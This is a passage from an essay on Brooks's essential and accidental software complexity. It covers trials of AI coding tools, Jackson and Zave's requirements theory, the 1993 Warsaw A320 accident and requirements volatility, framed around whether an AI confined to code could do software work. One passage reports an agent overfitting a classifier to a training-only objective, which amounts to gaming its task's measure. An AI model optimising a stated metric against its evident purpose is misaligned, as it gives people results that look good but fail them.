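Dubach's range measures the accidental share no better than O'Reilly's 20% does. Suppose the clinic's programmer spends an hour writing the code that selects tomorrow's appointments, and realizes halfway through that Monday's patients will get no reminder. A time study would record an hour of coding, although the most valuable part was working out a rule. The next hour might go to a meeting about which server to rent, which the study would record as discussion even though it is accidental work. Code review and testing also mix essential and accidental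 work. To measure the share properly, researchers would have to sort the work by what the programmer was trying to settle, and programmers often settle two things at once.

The answer would also change with the tools. In the 100-hour project that a tool cut to 55 hours, the essential share rose from 50% to 91%, though the amount of essential work stayed the same. Coding agents also make the hours harder to count. Developers in one recent experiment had difficulty reporting how long a task had taken because they often worked on something else while the agent was running.

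### Controlled trials of AI and development speed

Researchers can also give programmers a better tool and see how much faster they get. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a well-known trial of this in July 2025, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes its abstract. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. They chose the tasks from their own lists and divided large ones into pieces of an hour or two. METR then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are very weak models by current standards.

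Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster. This is a good reason to be careful with self-reported gains.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they do not trust the results. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten returning developers and by 4% for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% over the whole sample and 25% for the developer who gained most.

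These estimates are probably too low, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. One avoided tasks that they estimated would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Luu's objection therefore applies to this trial, since the tasks with the largest gains are missing from the data because nobody wants to do them without AI. If that developer's estimate is right, and the essential work takes equally long either way, at least nine-tenths of the 20 hours is spent on accidental work.

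Earlier trials with simpler tools found gains. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports a 55.8% improvement with AI in an experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which developers wrote an HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes this as faster completion of the task. If that means the developers took 55.8% less time, they worked about 2.3 times as fast. In field experiments by Cui and colleagues, 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company completed 26% more tasks on average with AI. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that the gain was concentrated among junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

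The newest trial is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from late November. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Because everyone had an AI, the pilot measures only the gain from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6. The gain over working without AI could be much larger.

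All these trials leave out much of the essential part of the work. METR's developers had to describe each task before they learned whether they could use AI, so they had already decided what to work on. The HTTP server and the training program also had goals set in advance. A speed-up on such tasks tends to overstate how much AI speeds up a whole project that begins with somebody asking for "something that reminds people".

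Studies of whole firms cover more of the work, though the tools are not assigned at random. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI tools at different times. After a firm adopted coding agents, its developers wrote 30% more lines of code, but the number of work items they finished did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision. Among the GitHub developers that Demirer and colleagues studied, those who used every kind of AI tool produced about 17 times as many lines of code but only 1.3 times as many releases.

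Demirer and colleagues give a formula for such losses. Suppose that a 1% increase in code raises the output of the next stage by *θ*%, and that people's effort at that stage stays fixed. Let *σ* measure how easily extra code can replace that effort. If *σ* is below 1, even an unlimited supply of code raises output only by a factor of

(1 − *θ*)<sup>*σ*/(*σ* − 1)</sup>

Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, which makes the exponent −1/3. The maximum gain from unlimited code is then a factor of 1.26 when *θ* is 0.5 and 2.15 when *θ* is 0.9. Brooks's arithmetic gives a larger gain because it assumes that people can spend the hours they save on the remaining work. Demirer and colleagues call their assumption of fixed effort a significant simplification, since developers would in practice shift some of their time to the later stages.

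### Whether any gain exceeds two

If essential work takes as long as before, every hour that a tool saves must have been spent on accidental work. Accidental work must then have taken up at least the fraction of time saved, which is 1 − 1/gain.

| Comparison | Gain in speed or output | Smallest accidental share consistent with it |
|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025: 16 developers | 0.84 | none |
| METR, follow-up: 10 returning developers | 1.22 | 18% |
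| METR, follow-up: 47 new developers | 1.04 | 4% |
| Cui and colleagues: 4,867 developers | 1.26 | 21% |
| Peng and colleagues: HTTP server | about 2.3 | 56% |
| METR, late 2026: Fable 5 against Opus 4.6 | 1.8 | 45% |

The last column gives only minimums. A small gain may mean that most of the work is essential, or just that the tool is not very good. METR's first trial, where AI slowed people down, is no evidence of how large the essential part is. The column also applies only to the tasks in each trial, and in the last row to work that people were already doing with Opus 4.6.

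The HTTP server experiment exceeds the limit of 2 if its figure is a reduction in time, but we would expect the accidental share to be high in a short programming exercise with a fixed goal. The other reports of gains above 2 are less direct. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of the work rose only 1.4 to 2 times. METR also published an argument by Thomas Kwa about Anthropic, whose contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa infers, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents make the individual researchers more than twice as productive. That is plausible, but it depends on how much the extra code is worth, and the GitHub evidence gives some reason for doubt.

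A separate METR assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, while Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because the company would also have bought more computing power for its experiments. The rate at which models improve does not measure how fast programmers finish a given piece of software.

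So some gains probably exceed a factor of 2 on particular kinds of work, but no controlled trial cited here shows a gain that large across the whole job of building software. Such a result may be hard to get. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, argues that development speed has no objective measure because features and bugs have no standard size.

Brooks made his guess in 1995, so his limit covers all the improvements since then combined. If better version control, testing and libraries had already made the same work 1.5 times faster before AI arrived, solely by removing accidental difficulty, AI could make it at most another 1.33 times faster. Luu believes that building and testing a large project continuously, instead of once a week, should by itself double productivity. If he is right, programmers on such projects reached the limit long ago, and even a modest gain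 from AI takes them past it.

A proven threefold gain on comparable work would refute the limit of 2, but not Brooks's original argument against a tenfold gain or the distinction itself. The gain would mean either that the accidental share was at least two-thirds when the comparison began, or that AI shortened the essential work as well. Measuring how long the work took would not be enough to show which explanation is right. Someone would also have to record which decisions the AI made and which ones people had already made for it.

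## Whether the essential part lies outside the code

According to Premise 3, the essential part of software work lies outside the code, among users, institutions and changing circumstances. Brooks defines the essential part as whatever difficulty would remain however the programmer expressed the design, without saying where that difficulty lies. Some of it may have nothing to do with users or institutions, so Premise 3 needs an argument beyond the definition.

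A simple test separates the two properties. Suppose a capable programmer is locked in a room with the code, its tests and a written statement of the problem. A difficulty is inside the code if the programmer can resolve it there by thinking and trying things out, even if nobody has written the relevant lines yet. It is outside if the programmer would have to find out something about people, institutions or another organization's systems. This is the distinction that matters for confinement, because a confined AI would be in the same position as this programmer.

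Recent writers tend to skip the further argument. Sirqueira and Faciroli describe essential complexity as "rooted in the problem itself", by which they mean domain constraints, requirements and changing objectives. They don't consider problems that somebody has already stated completely. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* mixes the two properties in a single list, which includes understanding users' needs, designing abstractions and preserving modularity (keeping the parts of a program separate enough that a change to one doesn't disturb the rest). A programmer in the locked room could do much of the design work on that list, but could not find out what the users need.

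### Sorting the four properties

Two of Brooks's four properties, conformity and changeability, come largely from outside the code. Software has to conform to institutions and other people's systems, and users, laws and new machines put pressure on it to change. A programmer confined to the code could not discover that the phone company refuses messages after nine in the evening, or that a new privacy rule is coming.

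Complexity and invisibility can arise without any of this. The programmers of Stockfish, a chess engine, do not need to ask anyone for the rules of chess. Their program still has an enormous number of possible states, and the parts that search for moves, evaluate positions and divide the work among processors interact in ways that no single diagram captures. In *Out of the Tar Pit*, a paper on simplifying large systems, Moseley and Marks (2006) consider complexity the only significant one of Brooks's four properties. If they are right, a purely formal problem can have the most important of these properties.

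Complexity can also come from outside the program, as it did when the clinic's patients, sites and opening hours produced thirty-two cases. Brooks conceded in his 1995 reply that much of it comes from the program's own data structures and algorithms, but he gave no figure. He says this internal complexity comes from "the implementation itself", which is a little awkward because elsewhere in the chapter he calls the implementation process accidental. But his 1986 definition of the essence included algorithms and relationships among data, and he gives no sign of having changed his mind, so the natural reading is that a good deal of the essential difficulty is inside the code.

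Mathematical software is a good example. One of his correspondents, Van Snyder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, explained why people reuse it so successfully. It takes an enormous amount of thought per line, but mathematics provides a standard vocabulary for stating exactly what each component does. Its programmers therefore do very hard essential work but have little to learn from the customer.

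### Four cases

The two distinctions give four combinations.

| | Inside the code | Outside the code |
|---|---|---|
| **Essential** | A new algorithm | Payroll rules set by law |
| **Accidental** | Memory management | Another firm's awkward data format (disputed: Brooks counts it as essential) |

In the payroll case, suppose the law requires the clinic to pay one and a half times the normal rate for every hour above forty in a week. A receptionist who earns $20 an hour works 45 hours one week and 35 the next. Counting each week separately, the clinic owes $950 and then $700, for a total of $1,650. If the law allowed employers to average the two weeks, it would owe $1,600. To find out which figure is right, the programmer has to read the law or ask someone who knows it. Nobody can work it out by thinking about the program, and the answer will be the same in every programming language.

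Once somebody has written down all the payroll rules, an AI programmer confined to code can check how they interact. A single feature can therefore have essential difficulty both inside and outside the code.

Memory management is a clearer case. In a language such as C, the programmer has to reserve memory for the list of tomorrow's appointments and release it afterwards. If the program never releases the memory, it uses a little more every day until it crashes. Python does this bookkeeping automatically without changing what the clinic needs, so the difficulty is accidental.

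Even so, whether work is essential depends on what the program is for. *Essential Complexity* (Duncan, 2026) lists memory-safe systems programming among a few domains that are genuinely hard. For the people who write the part of Python that manages memory, deciding how to manage it is essential work, because that is the program's purpose. The same list includes distributed consensus (getting several computers to agree even when some of them fail) and compliance with retailers' rules for exchanging business documents electronically. Consensus is a formal problem, while the retailers' rules are whatever the retailers decided. Both are hard, so a problem's difficulty is a poor guide to whether its essential part lies outside the code.

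### An algorithm from November 2026

New algorithms are the most important case for premise 3, and AI recently produced a striking one. Suppose a company wants to connect four offices by cable. A cable costs $1,000 from A to B, $2,000 from B to C, $3,000 from A to C, $4,000 from C to D, and $5,000 from B to D. The cheapest network uses the $1,000, $2,000 and $4,000 cables, for a total of $7,000. Computer scientists call this a minimum spanning tree. You can easily find one by repeatedly adding the cheapest remaining cable that doesn't close a loop, but it is hard to determine how fast a method can be on very large networks.

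According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the best earlier deterministic method (one that makes no random choices) took time proportional to *n* α(*n*) for a network of size *n*, where α is the inverse of the Ackermann function. α grows so slowly that it stays below five for any network a computer could store. A randomized method had already achieved time proportional to *n*, and whether a deterministic one could match it had been a major open problem for decades. Aaronson's wife Dana had spent about two years on it.

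On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song settled the question in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They credit the main ideas entirely to an AI, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with minimal intellectual intervention from people. Their own work was to verify the ideas carefully and then simplify and clarify the presentation.

This is essential work in Brooks's sense, because the algorithm is the same in whatever language a programmer writes it. It is also wholly inside the code. The problem takes a couple of sentences to state, and solving it does not require any facts about customers. The division of labour even runs partly against premise 4, which has AI automating the accidental part and stopping there. Here the AI supplied the concepts, and people did some of the work of expressing them clearly. (They also did some essential work, since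 checking whether concepts are right is essential on Brooks's account.)

Moseley and Marks would classify the result differently. They treat complexity that arises from performance as accidental, and older methods already found the same tree, only more slowly. Brooks also counts fitting a program within limits of speed and memory as accidental work, but he means fitting a given design onto a machine. A new algorithm is a new design, so by his definition the result belongs in the essential row. But hardly anyone's software will run noticeably faster, since α stays below five, and inventing one algorithm falls far short of designing a large system.

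AI can do similar work on more practical problems. Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, gave a single Astra agent a file containing a problem's objective and constraints, and told it to design its own specialized algorithms. Ten of the problems came from MIPLIB, a public library of optimization problems. Nine years of work on commercial solvers and human-designed algorithms had failed to find or prove the best solutions to those ten. Rybin reports that the agent outperformed human-designed software across all his tests, taking about half an hour per problem on average. The agent could search the internet, and in a few cases the best solution was already in the literature.

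One of Rybin's tests also shows what can go wrong when the file leaves something out. He gave the agent a neural network for sorting small photographs into categories and framed the task as improving a numerical objective on the training images. The agent did so, and the network classified every training image correctly, but it was right on only 70% of new images, against 85% for an ordinary baseline. The objective did not measure performance on new photographs, which is generally what people want from an image classifier. The agent did well at the essential work of devising a method, but the problem it was given did not quite match the purpose of such a program.

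### A data format that somebody else designed

The last cell of the table is the disputed one. Suppose the clinic's second site keeps its appointments in old Excel files. *Why are the Microsoft Office file formats so complicated?*, a Joel on Software blog post, describes what a programmer would face reading such files without help. The specification for the Excel 97–2003 format is 349 pages long. Each file is also in effect a whole file system, which takes another nine pages to explain.

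Brooks counts this as essential, like any case of conformity, because redesigning the reminder program alone cannot remove it. Moseley and Marks define essential complexity more strictly, as complexity inherent in the problem as the users see it. Any complexity that could possibly be avoided while still satisfying the users is accidental. By that definition the complexity here is accidental, because patients do not care how a file stores dates and Microsoft could have designed a simpler format. Kleppmann (2012), in *The complexity of user experience*, sides with them and gives keeping legacy components running as an example of accidental complexity.

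In *Simplify!*, Friedrichsen goes further and argues that all four of Brooks's properties drive accidental complexity. For example, programmers who design software without thinking about what it will have to connect to end up with incompatible interfaces. Yet he also counts mandatory constraints, including legal and technical ones, as essential. If the second site refuses to change its system, the old format seems to be such a constraint, so it would count as essential under Friedrichsen's definition as well as Brooks's.

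As with Luu's irregular logs, the disagreement is mostly about what to hold fixed. Brooks asks what this programmer has to deal with, while Moseley and Marks ask what a programmer would have to deal with in an ideal world. Both questions are reasonable, and the format is outside the code on either answer. But if the critics are right, some accidental work is outside the code too, since somebody may have to phone the second site to ask what an unlabelled column means. So even an AI that did only accidental work could have a reason to contact people.

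Other people's software can also create difficulties that a programmer cannot see from the code. Shaw reports a case from an engineer named Binns, whose software measured wafers in a semiconductor plant. Binns changed some data that the software collected for internal use, and people elsewhere complained because they had come to rely on the data. A programmer who could see only Binns's code could not have known about them.

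### The narrower premise

A defender of premise 3 could adopt Moseley and Marks's definition, on which the essential part is what the users themselves have to be concerned with. For ordinary software, that part would be outside the code almost automatically. But Moseley and Marks also reject Brooks's view that most of the complexity left in software is essential. They believe, for instance, that an ideal system could do without the vast majority of the changing data that programs store. Premise 2, that the essential part is large, would then lose much of its support. Using Brooks's definition for premise 2 and Moseley and Marks's for premise 3 would give "essential" two meanings in the same argument.

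If we use Brooks's definition throughout, a narrower premise is still true. When software serves people or institutions, some of its essential difficulty lies outside the code, because resolving it takes facts or decisions that nobody can derive from the code or from a formal statement of the problem. This applies to the clinic's reminders and payroll, but not to the minimum spanning tree.

The narrower premise leaves open how much of the work depends on information from outside the code, and the possible gain depends heavily on that amount. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 50 are essential, as Brooks guessed, and 20 of those 50 depend on outside information, while all the accidental work is inside the code. An AI that removed only the accidental work would make the project 2 times faster, which is the familiar limit. If it also did the essential work inside the code, 20 hours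 would remain and the project would be 5 times faster. The figure of 20 is invented, and a real one can't be derived from Brooks's estimate of the essential share, because he was not measuring how much of the work depends on the world outside.

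## Requirements, specifications and the environment

A programmer confined to the code can work only from a written statement of the problem. In the 1990s the software consultant Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, worked out what that statement must contain for the programmer to need nothing else. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood basic issues such as who controls an event and what a requirement means. Their account is the best support for the hope that a programmer can be confined to code, because it describes a document that can separate coding from the rest of the world, although whoever writes that document must know a good deal about the world.

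### Machine and environment

In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) calls the computer running the finished software "the machine". For a lift, the environment includes the floors, the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. What counts as environment depends on the job. For people writing the core of an operating system, the environment is the rest of the computer and the programs running on it, so they could learn most of what they need without leaving their desks.

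The machine and the environment interact only through what Jackson calls shared phenomena, the events and states that belong to both. When the software turns on the lift motor, the same event happens in the program and in the motor switch. When a passenger gives up and leaves, that event happens only in the environment, and the machine cannot detect it. Each side controls different shared phenomena. The software controls the motor switch, but only the moving car can change the state of a sensor in the shaft.

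The lift's customer wants the car to come when somebody presses a button, and can say so without mentioning a computer. As at the clinic, facts about the environment have to connect what the program controls with what the customer cares about. Jackson keeps requirements and environment assertions apart, because a requirement expresses a wish (grammarians would call it optative) and an assertion states a fact (indicative). He writes their relation to the specification like this:

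E, S ⊢ R

E stands for the environment assertions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from E and S by deduction. If the machine behaves as S describes and the environment has the properties in E, the customer gets R. The deduction must not need any further knowledge of the environment, so any other fact it depends on must be added to E. In *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's work, van Lamsweerde adds that the statements must be consistent with each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a specification that contradicted E would formally satisfy every requirement.

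### The lift

Suppose the car is at floor 1 and somebody at floor 2 presses the button. The machine cannot move the car directly or see where it is. It can set the motor's direction, turn the motor on and off, and read the buttons and sensors. Jackson gives four facts about the equipment:

- When the motor is on and set upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The car can move only vertically, from one floor to the next.
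- The up-sensor at a floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- If the motor goes off while the car is rising, the car travels another 8 inches and halts.

These facts make a simple specification possible. When a request comes from floor 2, the machine must set the motor upwards and turn it on. When the up-sensor at floor 2 comes on, the machine must turn the motor off. The first two facts ensure that the car reaches the sensor's range, at which point it is 8.25 inches below the floor. It then travels another 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch below floor 2.

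This calculation assumes that the software reacts instantly. If the car rises half an inch before the motor switches off, it will stop a quarter of an inch above the floor instead. At an illustrative speed of 40 inches per second, half an inch takes 12.5 milliseconds. An engineer who wants the car to stop within a quarter of an inch of the floor would write a limit of 12.5 milliseconds into the specification. The programmer can meet this limit without knowing the car's speed or even that there is a car.

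Suppose the equipment wears out and the car needs 12 inches to halt. It will stop 3.75 inches above the floor and passengers may trip, although the program still meets its specification. The fault is in E, which is no longer true.

Sometimes no specification can satisfy a requirement. Jackson imagines a customer who also wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Suppose two people get in, one presses 5 and the other presses 8, and then one gets out at floor 3. The machine receives the same signals whichever of them leaves, so no program could work out which request to cancel. The customer would have to change the environment, perhaps by giving passengers badges that the lift could read. Jackson calls this environment engineering and treats it as a different job from developing software.

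### Deriving a specification

The lift's specification is easy to guess. A coin-operated turnstile at a zoo, an example from Jackson and Zave's *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995), takes more thought. The customer's main requirement is that nobody should enter without paying, so entries must never exceed coins. Coins and entries need not alternate, so a teacher can pay for a whole class at once. The machine can detect a coin or a push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect an entry or make anyone pay.

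Jackson and Zave therefore look for facts that connect entries with something the machine controls. A visitor has to push the barrier before entering, and the next visitor cannot push until the first is through. Entries can never exceed pushes, so it is enough to stop pushes from exceeding coins:

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

Nobody can push a locked barrier, so the machine has to lock it when the number of pushes reaches the number of coins. If the teacher puts in three coins, three children can push, and the barrier must lock before a fourth push. The turnstile's hydraulics leave at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push. The machine therefore has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier after the last paid push. A second requirement, that people who have paid can get in, means the machine must unlock the barrier within 250 milliseconds.

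Jackson and Zave insist that a specification mention only shared phenomena, constrain only events that the machine controls, and make each action depend only on what has already happened. Without the last rule, a programmer might have to predict whether a visitor was about to push the barrier.

### The Warsaw landing of 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the six crew and one of the 64 passengers died. The accident has become a standard example in requirements engineering. Van Lamsweerde suggests that it may have been caused by a false assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving on the runway. The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives a more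 complicated account.

The A320 slows down after landing using ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. The spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. The reversers turn the engine exhaust forwards. Opening the spoilers or reversers fully in the air would be dangerous, so the software has to determine whether the aircraft is on the ground, which it can do only through sensors.

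| Device | Condition for it to work | At Warsaw, time after the first wheels touched |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main shock absorbers compressed, or wheels on both main legs turning faster than 72 knots | Fully open after 11 seconds |
| Thrust reversers | Both main shock absorbers compressed | Full reverse thrust after 14 seconds |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both main legs above 80% of a computed reference speed | Working after about 13 seconds |

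Compressing one shock absorber takes a load of at least 6.3 tonnes. The spoiler design therefore relied on the environment assertion that a landed aircraft has either that much weight on each main leg or wheels spinning fast on both. The reversers relied on weight alone, so van Lamsweerde's assumption about turning wheels cannot explain why they were late.

At Warsaw the assertion was false for nine seconds. The pilots had tilted the aircraft to the right against a crosswind, and its right leg touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The recorders show that the left leg touched down at 1,525 metres. The aircraft was also going too fast. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimates that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. The two shock absorbers needed a total of 12.6 tonnes. Even with level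 wings, the braking would have started about four seconds late. The wheel-speed test also failed, because the tyres on the ground slid on a layer of water and did not spin up.

The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots. The Main Commission found that it had been serviceable, and the spoilers and reversers worked once the conditions for deploying them were met. The software had met its specification, but the pilots had no braking after landing and could not override the software.

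Both the braking logic and the crew's decisions contributed to the accident. The commission names the crew's incorrect decisions as the cause, and adds that the design of the aircraft also affected what they did. The crew continued the landing in a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, when they could still have climbed away and tried again. Leyman calculates that if contact by one main leg and the nose wheel had been enough to start the braking, the aircraft would have stopped after 2,745 metres, just inside the runway. But with the logic unchanged, a level landing at the highest speed and tailwind that Lufthansa's manual allowed would have taken only 2,225 metres. He thinks it is not worth trying to single out one cause.

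Leyman also found that the logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual let pilots add 15 knots when they expected windshear, a sudden change in the wind, which left a margin of 8 knots. Lufthansa's let them add 20, which left a margin of 3, in winds that might reach 30 knots. So whether it was safe to rely on the assertion depended partly on a number in an airline's manual, which a programmer could not have found in the code.

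### The specification as a boundary

Jackson and Zave's account gives confinement a precise meaning. The specification is a boundary in the sense that a programmer who has S can write the program and check that it is correct without knowing E or R. The turnstile's programmer would deal with four kinds of signal and two time limits, and would not need to know that the signals came from a zoo. An AI could work the same way. It would not have to predict what visitors do, because the people who wrote S would already have done that and turned their predictions into conditions on signals.

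Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, separates checking a program against its specification from checking that the specification satisfies the requirement. He also asks whether the engineers have found all the relevant requirements, and whether they have found and understood all the relevant facts about the environment. If the specification is precise enough, checking the program against it is entirely objective, and he thinks it might be automated. That check would have found nothing wrong at Warsaw, where somebody needed to ask whether an aircraft that has landed always presses hard on both legs.

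Unlike the programmer, the person who derives S from R has to know E, and chooses the machine's behaviour for its effects in the environment. Jackson and Zave have the machine lock the barrier because a locked barrier prevents a push, and nobody can enter without a push. Whether choosing an action for its predicted result in this way amounts to dangerous planning is a separate question.

Instead of giving a confined AI S alone, its owners could give it E and R and let it derive S. E, S and R are all written statements, so finding an S that fits a precise E and R is a problem in logic. An AI in the locked room could solve it, much as GPT-6.2 Astra worked on the minimum spanning tree from a formal statement. People outside would still have to make sure that E was true and that R was what the customer wanted. The AI would never need to contact a visitor, but it would be reasoning about how to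 affect visitors, so this is a weaker form of confinement than giving it S alone.

Giving an AI only S also has drawbacks. The turnstile's specification allows the machine to lock the barrier immediately after the last paid push or to wait for up to 760 milliseconds. Jackson and Zave prefer a machine that waits, because the turnstile runs more smoothly if another coin arrives and makes locking unnecessary. A programmer who knows only S has no reason to choose the machine that waits. A programmer who knew only the A320's braking conditions could not have warned anyone about fast landings on wet runways.

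In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, Jackson says there is good reason to think that most failures in software development do not come from programs failing to satisfy their formal specifications. If he is right, an AI that always met its specifications would still not prevent most failures. Its owners might then want to tell it more about the environment so that it could catch mistakes in the specifications, which would make it less confined.

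### Why the boundary is hard to draw

Jackson gives two reasons why it is hard to be sure that E is true. One is that the environment is usually informal. Engineers have built computers so carefully that people can rely on a formal description of them. Nobody has to wonder what it means for an instruction to copy a value from one register to another. Most of the world can't be described so reliably. People use words such as "sale" and "payment" in different senses, and even when they agree on the sense, they can't always tell whether the word applies. For example, an airline's software seems to need the concept of a flight, but it is not obvious whether a cancelled flight is still a flight, or whether two planes flying one busy shuttle service at the same time count as one flight or two.

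Jackson's remedy is to start from things people can recognize reliably. He would use take-offs and landings instead of flights, and define a trip as a take-off by a particular plane followed by its next landing. For each basic term, the engineer writes a designation, an informal rule for recognizing the thing. "The mother of *y*" is a poor rule because it doesn't settle whether adoptive mothers count, and "the genetic mother of *y*" is better. No such rule is perfect, but it can be good enough for a particular system. For example, "*b* is a bird" works for a children's zoo but not for a study of evolution.

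Poor designations can cause serious trouble. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the control panel indicated that an open valve was shut. The indicator showed only whether current was reaching the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson argues that the lack of a clear designation for "shut" made this mistake easy. The A320's manual has a similar weakness. Ladkin (1995), in *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System*, quotes its description of the ground spoilers, which extend "At MLG [main landing gear] touch down". The passage does not specify how much weight counts as touching down. At Warsaw the crew had the false impression that both legs were on the runway, when the software had not yet detected enough weight on the left one.

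Jackson's other reason is that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions. In one of his examples, a warehouse's stock equals the deliveries minus the goods sent out, as long as nobody steals anything. Van Lamsweerde describes software that releases a car's handbrake when the motor speeds up, because that normally means the driver has pressed the accelerator and wants to leave. But the air conditioning can also speed up the motor, so on a hot day the handbrake might release when the driver wants to stay put. An engineer working on handbrakes would have little reason to look into air conditioning.

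Engineers can search for exceptions systematically. Van Lamsweerde recommends assuming that each doubtful assertion is false and working out what could make it false. This method would probably catch the air conditioning case, but it relies on what the engineers already know about the domain, so it can miss an exception that depends on a fact nobody has thought of.

An assertion can also be true for one customer and false for another. In Easterbrook's example, a door unlocks for anyone who enters a valid password, on the assumption that authorized people remember their passwords and keep them secret. That may be true in an office, but in a care home, residents who can't remember their passwords may share them, and the same program will then let the wrong people in while still meeting its specification.

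Some assertions are predictions. Jackson points out that E has to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is in use, and the machine may change people's habits in ways that are very hard to foresee. The clinic's programmer assumed that patients read their texts, but the software could make that false if the clinic starts sending several a week and patients stop reading them. Requirements can change too, and some go unstated.

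Engineers also have to decide where to put the boundary between the software and its environment. Van Lamsweerde notes that they rarely know this when they begin. The handbrake could release when the driver presses a button, when the driver speaks a command, or when the software infers that the driver wants to leave. Inferring this requires different inputs from detecting a button press, and it replaces a judgment that the driver used to make.

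The choice of requirement matters in the same way. Jackson and Zave ask whether the requirement is about the turnstile, admitting visitors, or the zoo's profits. If it is about profits, the developers might reasonably recommend free entry or selling the zoo for redevelopment. Somebody has to settle the requirement before anyone can write a specification, and the wider the requirement, the more of the world that person has to understand.

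## Requirements that change and requirements nobody states

Requirements change because customers learn more about their problem as the work goes on. Customers also leave out things that seem too obvious to mention, and they know some things that they could not put into words if they tried. So a customer can't hand over a specification once and be done, and somebody outside the locked room has to keep revising it.

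### A government project with 282 changes

The simplest way to measure requirements volatility is to count changes. *Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle* (Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell, 2004) divides the number of requirements added, deleted or modified in a given period by the total number of requirements. If the clinic has 20 requirements for its reminder program and in one month adds two, drops one and rewords another, the volatility is 20%. But a count gives a reworded sentence the same weight as a new feature. Another measure divides the time spent on all changes to a requirement by the time originally estimated for it. If the clinic's programmer estimated 10 days for sending texts, and later changes took 4 and 11 days, the volatility of that requirement is 150%.

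A software company with offices in England and Ireland kept detailed records of the number and cost of requirement changes on a system it built for a government customer between April 2009 and August 2010, and researchers worked with the company to analyse the records. The project delivered 240 requirements and took 4,222 days of effort. The company recorded 282 changes, about four a week, and spent 2,405.5 days on them, or 57% of the total effort. Only 40 of the requirements never changed. These figures are probably more reliable than most estimates of effort, because the customer and the company had to agree on the cost of each change for invoicing.

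The researchers sorted the changes by source. They left out the only change that came from the wider market, which cost 30 days.

| Source of change | What happened | Median cost | Most common way people discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's organisation | The customer's own policies or procedures changed | Highest | Events outside the project (59%) |
| Vision | The customer wanted a different product | Second | Demonstrations and reviews (50%) |
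| Specification | People understood the problem better | Third | Testing (63%) |
| Solution | The technical design changed | Lowest | Turning one piece of work into the next, such as a specification into code (100%) |

Changes to the specification accounted for 46% of the total cost, the largest share, although a typical one cost less than a typical change in the customer's organisation. The specification changes came from better understanding of the problem, not necessarily from any change in the world. Events outside the project led to only 16% of the cost. One example was a study of which browsers the customer's staff used, which changed the list of browsers the system had to support. The project manager thought nobody could have discovered that change earlier. But more time or better techniques might have revealed changes to screen layouts sooner.

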